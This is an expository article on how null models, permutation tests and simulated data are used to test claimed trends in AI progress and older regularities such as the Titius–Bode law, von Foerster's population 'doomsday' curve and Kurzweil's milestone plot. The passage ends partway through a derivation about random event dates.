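# Testing Claimed Regularities in AI Progress Against Chance: Null Models, Permutation Tests and Trends That Failed

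## How a null model tests a claimed trend

A claimed regularity is a stated pattern in the progress of artificial intelligence that someone holds to be more than coincidence. Researchers often report such patterns, including formulas by which a model's prediction error falls as the model grows, sizes at which new abilities seem to appear suddenly, and measures of capability that double every so many months. Forecasters extend these patterns into the future, so it matters whether a pattern reflects something lasting about the technology or only a few points that happened to line up.

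Statisticians test a claimed pattern by comparing the real data with data from a null model, a procedure that generates data without the pattern. The procedure can be as simple as shuffling the dates on a list of scores. The analyst chooses a test statistic, a number that measures how regular the data look, and computes it for the real data and for many sets of null data. If the null data often look just as regular, the pattern is weak evidence of a law. The classic example is the spacing of the planets, which seems to follow a simple numerical rule.

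A claimed trend raises three separate questions: whether there is a trend at all, whether the evidence favours the claimed shape over other shapes, and whether the claimed trend predicted data collected later. A quantity may clearly be rising while nobody can tell whether the rise is exponential, and a curve with the wrong formula may still predict well for a year or two.

The p-value is the usual measure of how often null data match the real data. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), from the American Statistical Association, informally defines it as the probability, under a specified statistical model, that a summary of the data would be at least as extreme as the value observed. As the statistician Philip Stark (2016) explained, if the p-value is small, either the explanation under test is wrong, or it is right and something unlikely happened.

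A p-value of 0.01 means that, if the null model is true, there is a 1% chance of data at least as extreme as those observed. People very often misread it as a 1% chance that the null model is true, but that probability also depends on how plausible the null model was beforehand. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies of more than 15,000 students, researchers and professionals and found misreadings in every group, including people with substantial statistical training. A small p-value also doesn't mean a large effect, since with enough data even a tiny upward drift produces one.

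### Shuffling the dates

Suppose six AI models came out in six successive years, and each scored higher on some test than the one before. Under the simplest null model, release date is unrelated to score, so all 6! = 720 orders of the scores are equally likely. One possible test statistic is the number of pairs of models in which the later one scored higher. It reaches its maximum of 15 only when the scores rise every year, which happens in one of the 720 orders. The p-value is therefore 1/720, or about 0.0014.

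This is a permutation test: it builds its null data by shuffling labels, here the dates, among the real observations. Ronald Fisher described the idea in 1935 and assumed that the analyst would go through every possible order. That soon becomes impractical, because twenty models have more than two billion billion orders. Analysts today shuffle at random instead, perhaps 999 times, recompute the test statistic after each shuffle, and count how many shuffles give a value at least as extreme as the real one. The p-value is then

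p = (1 + number of null results at least as extreme) / (1 + number of shuffles).

Many published analyses have left out the added 1s, but *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) explains why they are needed. If the null model is true, the real order is just one more random draw, so when its test statistic is ranked with those of 99 shuffles, it is equally likely to hold any of the 100 places. The real data will therefore beat all 99 shuffles one time in a hundred by chance, and the correct p-value when that happens is 1/100. Without the added 1s it would be zero, which would mean that chance could never have produced the result. Equivalently, as *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) notes, the analyst can count the unshuffled order as one of the shuffles and take the plain proportion.

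The error is small for a single test and serious for many. Phipson and Smyth describe a researcher who tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if no gene differs between the groups, about 30 genes will get a p-value of exactly zero, and no correction for the number of tests can remove them. Someone who screens hundreds of benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) for trends runs the same risk. When there are very few possible orders, the formula is slightly too cautious. For the six models, 999 random shuffles would produce the perfect order between one and two times on average, giving a p-value near 0.0024 instead of 0.0014.

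Either figure is enough to reject "no trend", but neither shows the shape of the trend. The scores 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 rise in a straight line, the scores 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 double each time, and the scores 1, 50, 60, 65, 67, 68 level off. All three series have 15 rising pairs and a p-value of 1/720.

### Why a good fit is easy to get

Claims about shape often rest on R², the share of the variation in the data that a fitted curve accounts for. An R² of 1 means that every point lies on the curve. Almost any steadily rising curve will have an R² above 0.9 on almost any steadily rising series. For example, suppose six yearly scores are the squares 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36. The true rule is quadratic, but a straight line has an R² of 0.96, and an exponential curve, fitted as a straight line through the logarithms of the scores, has an R² of 0.94. Most of the variation in a rising series is the difference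 between low early values and high late ones. Any rising curve captures that difference, so the rival shapes differ only in how well they fit the small remainder.

A straight line can fit a series with a fairly high R² even when the series has no trend. In a random walk, each value is the previous value plus a random step that is as likely to go down as up. Nelson and Kang (1983), in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, found that a straight line fitted to such a series has an R² of around 0.44, however long the series is. They also found that the conventional tests for a trend are strongly biased towards finding one in these series.

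A random walk with no trend can still produce a significant result in a permutation test. The test assumes that, under the null model, the observations are independent draws from the same distribution. In a random walk each value starts from the last one, and shuffling the dates destroys that link, so the walk will look far more orderly than its shuffled versions. Results from AI models may depend on earlier results in a similar way, since developers usually build each model on the methods of its predecessors. An analyst who suspects this needs a null model that includes the dependence.

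### Record series

Charts of AI progress often show only the models that beat all earlier ones, called the frontier or the state of the art. Their scores form a record series, which rises by construction and would do so even if every score were pure chance.

The number of records to expect from chance is easy to work out. Suppose that n models receive independent random scores, with no ties. The first model is a record automatically. The second beats the first with probability 1/2. In general, the highest of the first k scores is equally likely to sit in any of the k positions, so the kth model is a record with probability 1/k. The expected number of records is the sum

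1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n,

which is about 5.2 for n = 100. The distribution of the scores makes no difference to this result, as *Record statistics of a strongly correlated time series* (2017) points out; they could follow a bell curve or any other continuous distribution. The spread around the average is wide, with a standard deviation of about 1.9 records for 100 scores, so six records would be quite ordinary.

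In the six-model example, the p-value of 1/720 is therefore valid if those six were all the models anyone had tested. If they were the six record-holders among a hundred, they were certain to be in rising order, and shuffling their dates produces a meaningless result. The remedy is to shuffle all hundred models, pick out the records from each shuffled list, and compare those record series with the real one. Records can still be informative under this test. For example, twenty records among a hundred models would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

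The expected number of chance records grows only logarithmically with the number of scores, so doubling the scores from 100 to 200 adds about 0.7 of a record. But the number of AI models has grown quickly. If the total number of tested models doubled every year, purely random scores would set a new record about every 17 months on average, and a chart of those records could look like steady progress.

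### Simulated data and rival curves

Shuffling works for testing whether there is any trend, but testing a trend's shape usually requires a simulated null, also called a parametric bootstrap, in which the analyst generates null data from a fitted simpler model plus random noise. Suppose someone claims that a straight trend line bent upwards at some date. A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight line, because a straight line is a bent line whose bend has zero size. A better fit is therefore not evidence of a bend until the analyst knows how much noise alone would improve the fit.

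1. Fit the straight line and the bent line to the real data, and note the gain in fit.
2. Generate an artificial data set from the fitted straight line, with the same dates as the real data and random noise of the size seen around the line.
3. Fit both lines to the artificial data from scratch, including the search for the best date for the bend, and note the gain in fit.
4. Repeat the last two steps many times.
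5. Compute the p-value from the number of artificial gains at least as large as the real one, with the same added 1s as in a permutation test.

*An Overview of Mixture Models* (2008) describes nearly the same steps for testing whether a set of measurements comes from one group or a blend of several. The refitting in step 3 is easy to skip but essential. Searching for the best date gives the bent line many chances to fit noise in the real data, so it must have the same chances in the artificial data. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, called the refitting crucial for an unbiased p-value. For a p-value accurate to within about ε, they recommended generating at least 1/(4ε²) artificial data sets, which comes to 2,500 for an accuracy of 0.01.

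The result is reliable only if the simulated noise behaves like the real noise. If real scores tend to stay above or below the line for long stretches and the artificial ones do not, the artificial gains will usually be too small and the bend will look more convincing than it should.

Clauset and his co-authors also used simulation, but their null model was the claimed law itself. They were studying power laws, in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another, giving a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. In their test, a small p-value counts against the law, while a large one means only that the data haven't ruled it out. They drew 100 points from each of three distributions, only one of which was a power law, and all three samples looked roughly straight on logarithmic axes. With samples of that size or smaller, the test typically could not rule out a power law for any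 of the three. It ruled out a power law for the other two distributions only with more data. Many AI trends rest on a few dozen points, so it will often be impossible to say which shape is right.

A claimed law also needs comparing with an arbitrary-parameter baseline, a competing curve deliberately chosen without a principle behind it. In one version, the analyst takes a different curve with as many free parameters (adjustable numbers) as the claimed law, fits it with equal care and compares the results. A quadratic curve has three free parameters and can pass exactly through any three points with different dates, so a three-parameter law's match to three points is no evidence for it. In the other version, the analyst draws parameters at random from a plausible range and counts how often the resulting curve fits the data at least as well as the claimed law does. This version suits laws whose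 parameters somebody proposed instead of fitting. The range needs justification, because a very wide one produces many absurd curves that any sensible law would beat.

Rival formulas that fit the observed data about equally well can make very different predictions beyond it. Clauset and colleagues gave the example of earthquakes, where formulas that fit the ordinary ones equally well can differ enormously in how often they predict major ones. A current example in AI is time horizons, which measure how long a task AI systems can complete. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to data that the evaluation organisation METR had described as exponential.

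### Researcher degrees of freedom

All these calculations assume that the analyst would have run the same test whatever the data looked like. In practice, analysts make many decisions after seeing the data. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) called these choices "researcher degrees of freedom" and showed how much they can raise the false-positive rate.

Part of their demonstration was an experiment with a necessarily false conclusion. In the first account, twenty students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece, and then gave their birth dates. After adjustment for their fathers' ages, those who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger, with a p-value of 0.04. That account was true but incomplete. Later in the same article, Simmons and his co-authors disclosed that they had tested 34 students and left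 out a third song. They had also asked about ten other questions, any of which could have been used for the adjustment, and had checked the results after every ten or so participants with no fixed stopping point. Without the adjustment for father's age, the p-value was 0.33.

They also simulated 15,000 experiments for each of several kinds of flexibility, using random numbers with no real effect. At the conventional threshold of 0.05, a test should give a false positive 5% of the time. Choosing between two outcome measures, or their average, raised the rate to 9.5%. Being able to add ten participants to each group if the first result was not significant raised it to 7.7%, choosing whether and how to account for gender raised it to 11.7%, and being able to drop one of three experimental conditions raised it to 12.6%. All four together raised it to 60.7%.

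Gelman and Loken (2013) argued in *The garden of forking paths* that a p-value can mislead even when a researcher runs a single test in good faith, if different data would have led to a different test. One of their examples was a report by Beall and Tracy that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. Beall and Tracy replied that they had set out to test exactly one hypothesis, and Gelman and Loken took them at their word. But a pattern in red alone or pink alone would also have fit the theory. Beall and Tracy also compared days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle, which they counted as fertile, with all other days, whereas a similar study in the same journal that year compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25. Each choice was reasonable, but a p-value depends on what the researchers would have done with other data, so theirs did not have its usual meaning.

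An analyst of AI trends might plot the scores on a logarithmic axis because it makes them straighter, start the series in the year when the line becomes clean, and exclude one model as untypical. Each decision can be defended, but the p-value does not account for any of them. One partial remedy is to repeat the analysis under all the defensible choices and publish the full range of results. Another is preregistration, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before they have the data. *An evaluation of four solutions to the forking paths problem* (Rubin, 2017) weighs both, along with adjusting thresholds and abandoning this style of testing. Preregistration is hard to apply to past AI progress because the scores are usually public before anyone thinks of analysing them. The closest substitute is a dated forecast about models that do not exist yet.

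### Penalties, held-out data and new data

When several curves compete for the same points, the analyst needs some way to keep the most flexible one from winning merely because it is flexible. A common tool is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC. It starts from the likelihood, which is the probability that a fitted curve, together with its assumed noise, gives to the data that were actually observed. In the form that Clauset and colleagues used, the score is

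ln L − ½ k ln n,

where L is the highest likelihood the curve can reach, k is its number of free parameters and n is the number of data points. The curve with the highest score wins. (Many textbooks multiply everything by −2, so that the lowest score wins.) With 20 data points, ½ ln 20 is about 1.5. An extra parameter therefore has to make the data at least 4.5 times as probable to earn its place.

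The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) can show that a bend or an extra term doesn't improve the fit enough to justify the added parameters. But it ranks only the curves the analyst chose to compare, so the top-ranked curve may still be a poor one. Its penalty counts only the parameters in a curve's formula, so a starting year chosen by eye goes unpenalized even though it is effectively a free parameter. BIC is also an approximation for large n, so it may be unreliable for a chart with only a dozen models.

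Cross-validation tests the curves more directly. The analyst hides some of the data, fits each curve to the rest, measures how far each one misses the hidden points, and then repeats this with other points hidden. A curve that has been fitted to noise will usually miss badly. For trends over time, hiding points from the middle of the series rewards curves that fill gaps well, which nearly all sensible curves do. Hiding the most recent points and predicting them from the earlier ones is a harder test. Even then, the analyst has usually already seen the hidden points and may have chosen the candidate curves with them in mind.

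*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) includes that kind of backward-looking check. The study combines many benchmarks into a single scale of capability and estimates that the best models improve by 0.55 units a year, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. It also finds that a forecast from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the progress that followed. The check is useful because the forecast could have been much further off. But the researchers built the scale after the fact, and nobody had committed to the forecast at the time.

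The strictest out-of-sample test uses data that did not exist when researchers fixed the curve, so flexibility in the original analysis cannot improve the fit. Such tests are slow, and a failure is hard to interpret because the pattern may have been a coincidence from the start or may have been real until the world changed. A success supports a curve only to the extent that rival curves fail on the same data. If an exponential curve and an S-shaped curve both start at 1% of the S-curve's ceiling and grow at the same initial rate, then after three doublings the exponential is at 8% of that ceiling and the S-curve is at about 7.5%, a difference that ordinary measurement error would hide. After six doublings of the exponential, they are at 64% and 39%.

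## The Titius–Bode law and random planetary systems

The Titius–Bode law is an eighteenth-century formula for the distances of the planets from the Sun. It closely predicted the distances of Uranus and Ceres before they were discovered, but was far off for Neptune and Pluto. Statisticians and astronomers have compared it with random planetary systems for more than fifty years and still disagree about whether it is a coincidence, mainly because they have used different null models.

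Johann Daniel Titius published the rule in 1766, in a note to his German translation of a book by Charles Bonnet, and the better-known astronomer Johann Elert Bode made it popular. In modern notation it reads

r = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ,

where r is the distance from the Sun in astronomical units (AU). One AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Venus has n = 0, the Earth n = 1, and so on outwards. Mercury doesn't fit this numbering, because n = −1 would put it at 0.55 AU and its real distance is 0.39. Supporters of the law therefore give Mercury n = −∞, which makes the second term zero. The table compares the formula with the real distances, as the University of Oregon's *Titius-Bode Relation* lists them.

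| Body | n | Formula (AU) | Actual (AU) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | −∞ | 0.4 | 0.387 | +3% |
| Venus | 0 | 0.7 | 0.723 | −3% |
| Earth | 1 | 1.0 | 1.000 | 0% |
| Mars | 2 | 1.6 | 1.524 | +5% |
| Asteroids | 3 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0% |
| Jupiter | 4 | 5.2 | 5.203 | 0% |
| Saturn | 5 | 10.0 | 9.554 | +5% |
| Uranus | 6 | 19.6 | 19.22 | +2% |
| Neptune | 7 | 38.8 | 30.11 | +29% |
| Pluto | 8 | 77.2 | 39.54 | +95% |

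Titius knew only the six planets from Mercury to Saturn. Uranus, which William Herschel discovered in 1781, lay within 2% of the next distance in the series. Astronomers then searched for a body in the empty place at n = 3, and in 1801 Giuseppe Piazzi found Ceres, the largest asteroid, almost exactly there. The law had thus succeeded twice on new data. But Neptune, discovered in 1846, was far from its predicted place, and Pluto was at about half the predicted distance. According to *Astronomy* magazine (2006), so many people still tried to explain the law that *Icarus*, a leading journal of planetary science, stopped accepting papers that claimed to do so.

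A simpler rule than Titius's makes each planet's distance from the Sun a constant multiple of the previous one's, with one place left empty for the asteroids. The distances of Mercury and Saturn imply a multiple of about 1.71. This rule does worse than Titius's formula on Uranus, which it puts 15% too close to the Sun, but much better on Neptune and Pluto, which it misses by 8% and 20%. Most later researchers have studied general versions of the law like this one, in which the constants are free parameters.

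### Good, Efron and the choice of null

The statistician I. J. Good tested the law in 1969. His null model placed the planets at random distances, uniformly distributed on a logarithmic scale, so a planet was as likely to land between 1 and 2 AU as between 10 and 20. He calculated that the real distances were between 300 and 700 times more probable under the law than under the null model. This likelihood ratio looks like strong evidence for the law.

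*Fitting Selected Random Planetary Systems to Titius–Bode Laws* (Hayes and Tremaine, 1998) describes how Good reached his figure. He counted the asteroid belt as a planet and left out Mercury, Neptune and Pluto, then reduced the ratio by a guessed factor of five to account for the omissions. There are 120 ways to leave three bodies out of ten, so the penalty should arguably be larger, although few people would have seriously considered most of those choices.

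The statistician Bradley Efron criticized Good's null model in 1971. From Venus out to Neptune, each gap between neighbouring bodies is wider than the one before, so Efron proposed a null model in which the distances are random but the gaps must keep growing. Repeating Good's analysis with this model, he got a likelihood ratio of only 8 to 5 and concluded that there was "no compelling evidence for believing that Bode's law is not artifactual". Bruce Conway and Richard Zelenka repeated the analysis in 1988, leaving out only Pluto, and got a ratio of about one.

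The result changed so much because Titius's formula doubles the gap at nearly every step, so any random system with growing gaps already shares the law's most obvious feature. Such systems are very rare under a null model like Good's. When Hayes and Tremaine drew systems of nine planets uniformly on a logarithmic scale, only 0.4% had gaps that grew all the way out. Much of Good's ratio was probably evidence for growing gaps in general, which many other formulas would also produce.

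Efron's null model has the opposite weakness. His only reason for requiring growing gaps was that the law implies them, and Hayes and Tremaine objected that the requirement has no physical basis. The requirement does not depend on the planets' masses, for example. If an analyst builds most of a claimed pattern into the null model, the test will find little evidence for the pattern whether or not it is real. A constraint belongs in the null model only if there is independent reason to believe it.

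### Random systems that could survive

Hayes and Tremaine took their constraint from the physics of orbits. Planets that pass too close to each other disturb each other's paths, so a closely packed system will not last. The usual yardstick is the Hill radius, roughly the distance within which a planet's gravity dominates the Sun's. For a planet of mass M at distance r from the Sun, it is

h = r × (M / 3M☉)^(1/3),

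where M☉ is the mass of the Sun. The main version of their experiment went as follows.

1. Draw nine distances at random between 0.2 and 50 AU, uniformly on a logarithmic scale, and sort them.
2. Give the nine planets the masses of the real ones, in the real order.
3. If any two neighbours are closer than k times the sum of their Hill radii, discard the whole system and start again.
4. Continue until 4,096 systems have passed.
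5. Fit the curve a + b × cⁱ to each system, where i numbers the planets from 0 to 8. Measure the errors on a logarithmic scale, so that a 10% miss counts about equally for an inner and an outer planet.
6. Fit the real Solar System in the same way, and find the fraction of random systems that fit better.

The fraction in step 6 works like a p-value. Hayes and Tremaine ran the experiment with k set to 1, 2, 4 and 8, with several other spacing rules, and with no rule at all. Stricter rules rejected more systems, and at k = 8 the computer had to draw an average of 2,820 systems to find one that passed.

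With no spacing rule, the Solar System's fitting error (the sum of squared misses) was three to six times smaller than the average for the random systems. Stricter spacing rules removed this advantage. In the fits that left no empty place between Mars and Jupiter, 15% to 70% of the random systems fitted better than the Solar System.

The spacing rules have this effect because the Hill radius grows in proportion to a planet's distance from the Sun, so each planet keeps its neighbours out of a zone whose width is a fixed percentage of its distance. If every planet clears a zone of 25% on either side and the planets are packed as tightly as possible, each one is 1.67 times as far out as the last, an exact geometric progression. Looser packing adds noise to the progression. Hayes and Tremaine concluded that the law means only that stable planetary systems tend to be regularly spaced.

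They also gave the random systems the same allowances that supporters of the law had made for the Solar System. A fit could ignore up to three planets and leave one empty place in the widest gap, so each system could be fitted in 260 ways. With these allowances, the Solar System's error was 10 to 30 times smaller than the random average, and in the most favourable cases only about 4% of random systems fitted better. With the asteroid belt counted as a planet and no other exceptions, the Solar System fitted better than 90% to 98% of random systems.

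Hayes and Tremaine gave these results little weight, because earlier astronomers had designed the exceptions to suit the Solar System. Astronomers in another planetary system would have made different exceptions for their planets, and the possibilities are "essentially endless". Applying the same exceptions to the random systems does not solve this problem, because a fair comparison would give each random system the exceptions that suited it best.

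*Fitting random stable solar systems to Titius-Bode laws* (1997), a preprint of the study, also converts the results into likelihood ratios using Efron's procedure. The highest was about 5, or 8 with the asteroid belt included, compared with Good's 300 to 700.

The experiment shows why a null model must include the constraints that researchers already know about. Planets cannot stay in orbit at arbitrary distances from each other, so a null model that allows any spacing is wrong whether or not the Titius–Bode law holds. A tiny p-value against it may reflect only the missing constraint. The rules Hayes and Tremaine used were rough. Other researchers had estimated that a system like ours needs a k of about 13 or more to stay stable for a billion years, well above the largest value Hayes and Tremaine tried. They conjectured that random systems that survived a simulation of billions of years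 would fit the law even better, but they did not run that test.

### Why later studies disagree

Peter Lynch ran his own random simulations of planets and moons and reported in *On the Significance of the Titius-Bode Law* (2003) that the estimated probability of a chance match depends sensitively on the restrictions placed on the random orbits. He argued that nobody could say for certain whether such laws were significant. A year later Luboš Neslušan continued with Lynch's method and put the probability of a chance match at 0.3% without physical restrictions and 3% when he excluded orbits that were close together. Both figures are below the conventional 5% threshold, but adding one constraint raised the estimate tenfold.

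Neslušan's figures appear in *Non-randomness of exponential distance relation in the planetary system* (2017) by Vladimir Pletser, who believes that chance cannot explain the spacing. Pletser generated 1,000 systems of ten bodies with each of three random-number generators, and rejected any with neighbours too close together. In the Solar System, the correlation between the logarithm of a planet's distance from the Sun and its place in order from the Sun is 0.997. Between 3.4% and 5.4% of the random systems had a correlation above 0.995.

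These percentages are close to the 2% to 10% that Hayes and Tremaine found when they, like Pletser, counted the asteroid belt. The researchers disagree mostly about what the percentages mean. Hayes and Tremaine regarded counting the belt as a choice made to suit our planets, while Pletser treated the belt as an ordinary member of the system. Pletser also pointed out that the real planets are more widely spaced, relative to their distances, than the random ones. But the typical spacing of random planets depends on the distribution and range they are drawn from. Hayes and Tremaine warned that their choice of nine planets between 0.2 and 50 AU favoured a ratio near 2.

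The strongest recent claim for the law comes from a 2025 paper in *Monthly Notices of the Royal Astronomical Society*. In its preprint, *Exponential distance relation (aka Titius-Bode rule) in extra solar planetary systems* (2023), Dimitrios Krommydas and Fabio Scardigli tested the general law, in which each orbit is a constant multiple of the last, on the Solar System and 31 systems around other single stars, each with at least five known planets. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the orbital periods. A planet's period depends on its distance, so a regular pattern in one means a regular pattern in the other. The average R² was 0.966, compared with 0.905 for 4,000 random systems of five to eight planets. They concluded that they could reasonably rule out chance.

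The average of 0.905 for random numbers shows how much of the fit comes from sorting the planets by distance. In a companion article, *Lecar's Visual Comparison Method to Assess the Randomness of Bode's Law* (2017), Pletser plotted the sorted telephone numbers of ten town halls in Brussels and found a correlation of 0.98 with a straight line (R² of 0.96). He meant to show that visually comparing such plots proves nothing.

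Part of the gap between 0.905 and 0.966 comes from the null model. Krommydas and Scardigli drew each period uniformly between 0 and 1, which they called a first naive attempt. About nine in ten of those periods lie between 0.1 and 1, so on a logarithmic scale they crowd together at the top, with a few far below, and on average follow a curve. Periods drawn uniformly on a logarithmic scale would on average follow a straight line, and their R² would be somewhat higher. A spacing rule, which the random systems lacked, would have raised their R² further. The study therefore gives good evidence that real systems are more regular than one kind of unconstrained random system, but it does not show whether they are more regular than random systems that could survive.

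Krommydas and Scardigli knew of the earlier experiment and read it as support for their view. They argued that if the need for stability makes planets follow the law, then the law reflects a physical mechanism rather than chance. Hayes and Tremaine would probably agree about the mechanism. But stability does not single out 0.4, 0.3 or 2, the numbers that made the original formula striking. The general law has two free parameters, and Krommydas and Scardigli fitted them separately for every star.

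Krommydas and Scardigli compared the law with rival curves. On the six systems that the law fitted worst, a quadratic rule with the same number of parameters fitted even worse, with R² values of 0.68 to 0.86, compared with 0.86 to 0.95 for the law. A method that assigns a ratio of small whole numbers to each pair of neighbouring planets is more accurate for the Solar System, but they discounted that result because the method has at least ten free parameters.

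A single p-value is not enough in a case like this, because the answer can depend on the null model. Nobody knows exactly how far apart planets must be, so it is more informative to report how the comparison changes as the assumed minimum distance grows, as Hayes and Tremaine did. If an analyst reports only one distance, that choice partly determines the answer.

### Predictions for other stars

Planets around other stars allowed a test on new data. Bovaird and Lineweaver (2013), in *Exoplanet Predictions Based on the Generalised Titius-Bode Relation*, studied systems with at least four known planets and found that most followed the general law more closely than the Solar System does. Where a system fitted poorly, they assumed it had undetected planets and calculated where those should be. They also predicted one more planet beyond the outermost known one in each system, bringing the total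 to 141 predicted planets in 68 systems.

Chelsea Huang and Gáspár Bakos checked 97 of these predictions, in 56 systems, against three and a half years of data from the Kepler space telescope and found five candidate planets near the predicted periods (*Testing the Titius-Bode law predictions for Kepler multi-planet systems*, 2014).

Kepler would have missed many of the predicted planets even if they existed, because it detects a planet only if the orbit is edge-on to us and the planet is large enough to dim its star measurably as it passes in front. Huang and Bakos allowed for both limits and calculated that about 15 of the 97 should have been detectable. They expected about 11 between known planets and found three, and they expected about four beyond the outermost known planet and found two. The expected numbers depend on how common very small planets are, which is uncertain. Under a different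 assumption about this, the expected total falls to about 10 and the two outer planets are consistent with the predictions, but there are still fewer planets than expected between the known ones.

Huang and Bakos also found one planet that nobody had predicted, and it made its system fit the law much worse. Five of the six new planets lay where the law put them, but Huang and Bakos had searched harder in those places. They examined even weak signals by eye near the predicted periods and applied a stricter threshold everywhere else.

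They also ran a test that did not depend on finding any planets. It compared the ratios between neighbouring periods in systems that already fitted the law and systems that needed extra planets to fit it. With the predicted planets added, far too many pairs in the second group had period ratios close to 3 to 2. The probability of so large a difference by chance was 3 × 10⁻¹¹. The test assumes that both groups should have the same pattern of ratios, although Bovaird and Lineweaver had separated the systems by how regular they were.

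Krommydas and Scardigli have since made seven predictions of their own, one for each system with an R² below 0.95. For example, they predict a planet with a period of about 56 days around the star Kepler-186, and adding it raises that system's R² from 0.93 to 0.99. Hayes and Tremaine found that inserting an empty place improved the fit in about 65% of cases, so the better fit is not evidence that the planet exists.

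## Kurzweil's milestones and other curves that end in a singularity

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a formula gives an infinite value. Several writers have fitted formulas to human history that reach a singularity in the first half of this century. The best known is the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose plot of milestones runs from the origin of life to the computer. The plot resembles the general Titius–Bode law, with ages in place of planetary distances, because each milestone is older than the next by a roughly constant factor. An older curve of this kind describes human population growth, and enough time has passed to test it.

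### World population and the year 2026

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published an article in *Science* with the title *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They collected 24 estimates of world population over two thousand years and fitted the formula

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the number of people and t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87, the bottom of the fraction shrinks to zero and N becomes infinite.

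This pattern is called hyperbolic growth. Each doubling takes about half as long as the one before, so an endless series of doublings fits into a finite time, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … adds up to 1. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so the quantity never becomes infinite. Some analysts have fitted hyperbolic curves to AI time horizons. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, worked out the doubling times the formula implied. The population was doubling about every 30 years in 1960, and it would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

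The curve fit well, with a typical error of about 7%. The exponent was a free parameter, and its fitted value was within 1% of 1. The date was uncertain by 5.5 years either way. The exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

The formula also did well on new data for about three decades. It gives about 5 billion people for 1990, when there were 5.3 billion. Stuart Umpleby published a check in *Science* in 1987, titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the accuracy began to falter only around 1993. The error then grew quickly, and for 2023 the formula gives around 50 billion people, when there were about 8 billion. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. Rocha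 (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, replied to such critics that the article was tongue-in-cheek and that von Foerster expected societies to limit their own growth.

Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, refitted the curve with modern data. If a population N grows hyperbolically, 1/N falls in a straight line towards zero, so any departure is easy to see. Yakovenko found that 1/N followed such a line from about 1800 to 2000, on course to reach zero in 2030, but bent away from it after 2000. Before 1700 the population had followed a different, much slower curve, so a single hyperbola does not quite fit the whole two thousand years.

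The date of the singularity was also less certain than it looked. Yakovenko describes an earlier study by Johansen and Sornette, who used data up to 2000 and tried singularity dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050. The best-fitting exponents were 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14, and Yakovenko considers all three consistent with a simple hyperbola. A small change in the exponent can therefore move the date by a decade.

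Yakovenko replaced the hyperbola with a curve that peaks at 8.23 billion people in 2030. By construction, the curve peaks in the year the hyperbola would have become infinite, so the peak year is not an independent fit to the data. The United Nations expects a peak of 10.3 billion in the 2080s, according to Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026).

### The milestone plot

Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) includes a plot called "Countdown to Singularity". According to the plot's list of sources, *Chart Countdown to Singularity*, the horizontal axis shows how many years ago an event happened and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic. The events, which include the first life, the first stone tools, agriculture, writing and the computer, lie close to a straight line. The gaps between events shrink from billions of years to a few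 decades.

Kurzweil treats the line as evidence that biological evolution and technology belong to one accelerating process. In Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*, he said the rate of "paradigm shifts" doubles roughly every decade. If that continues, very large changes should soon follow each other within years. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that machines would surpass human intelligence within a few decades. The dates in his forecasts come mainly from a separate trend in the price of computing power, which led him to expect a $1,000 computer with the power of a human brain in about 20 years and a singularity in 2045. He uses the milestones to argue that such acceleration has a long history, so a flaw in the plot would not refute the forecast about computing.

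Kurzweil's line stopped about 30 years before the book came out. Kevin Drum tested the plot in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005) by extending the line to the previous month. On the extended line, inventions on the scale of the telephone should have been arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied by email that nobody can validly extend a plot with a logarithmic time axis, because such an axis never reaches the future. He said the plot shows only that the pace had accelerated in the past, and that a forecast needs an ordinary time axis on which the rate of change grows exponentially.

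That reply creates a difficulty, because the milestones do not grow exponentially on an ordinary time axis. If the rate had doubled every decade for the past thousand years and the gap today were ten years, the gap a thousand years ago would have been about 10³¹ years. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, who believes that the pattern is real, showed that it is hyperbolic. He fitted the formula

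y = 2.054 / (2029 − t),

where y is the number of milestones per year, to a list that Kurzweil had taken from the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis. Before rounding, the exponent of the bottom part was 1.003, and R² was 0.999.

### What random dates look like on the plot

*Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts*, a 2006 blog post, came close to supplying a null model for this pattern. It assumes that someone writing a list of events spaces them evenly along a logarithmic timeline, and proves that every gap is then proportional to the event's age. The derivation below is original and uses random dates instead of even spacing.

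Suppose that the ages of events are random and uniformly distributed on a logarithmic scale. Let a be the age of one event and b the age of the next. The gap between them is

a − b = a × (1 − R), where R = b/a.

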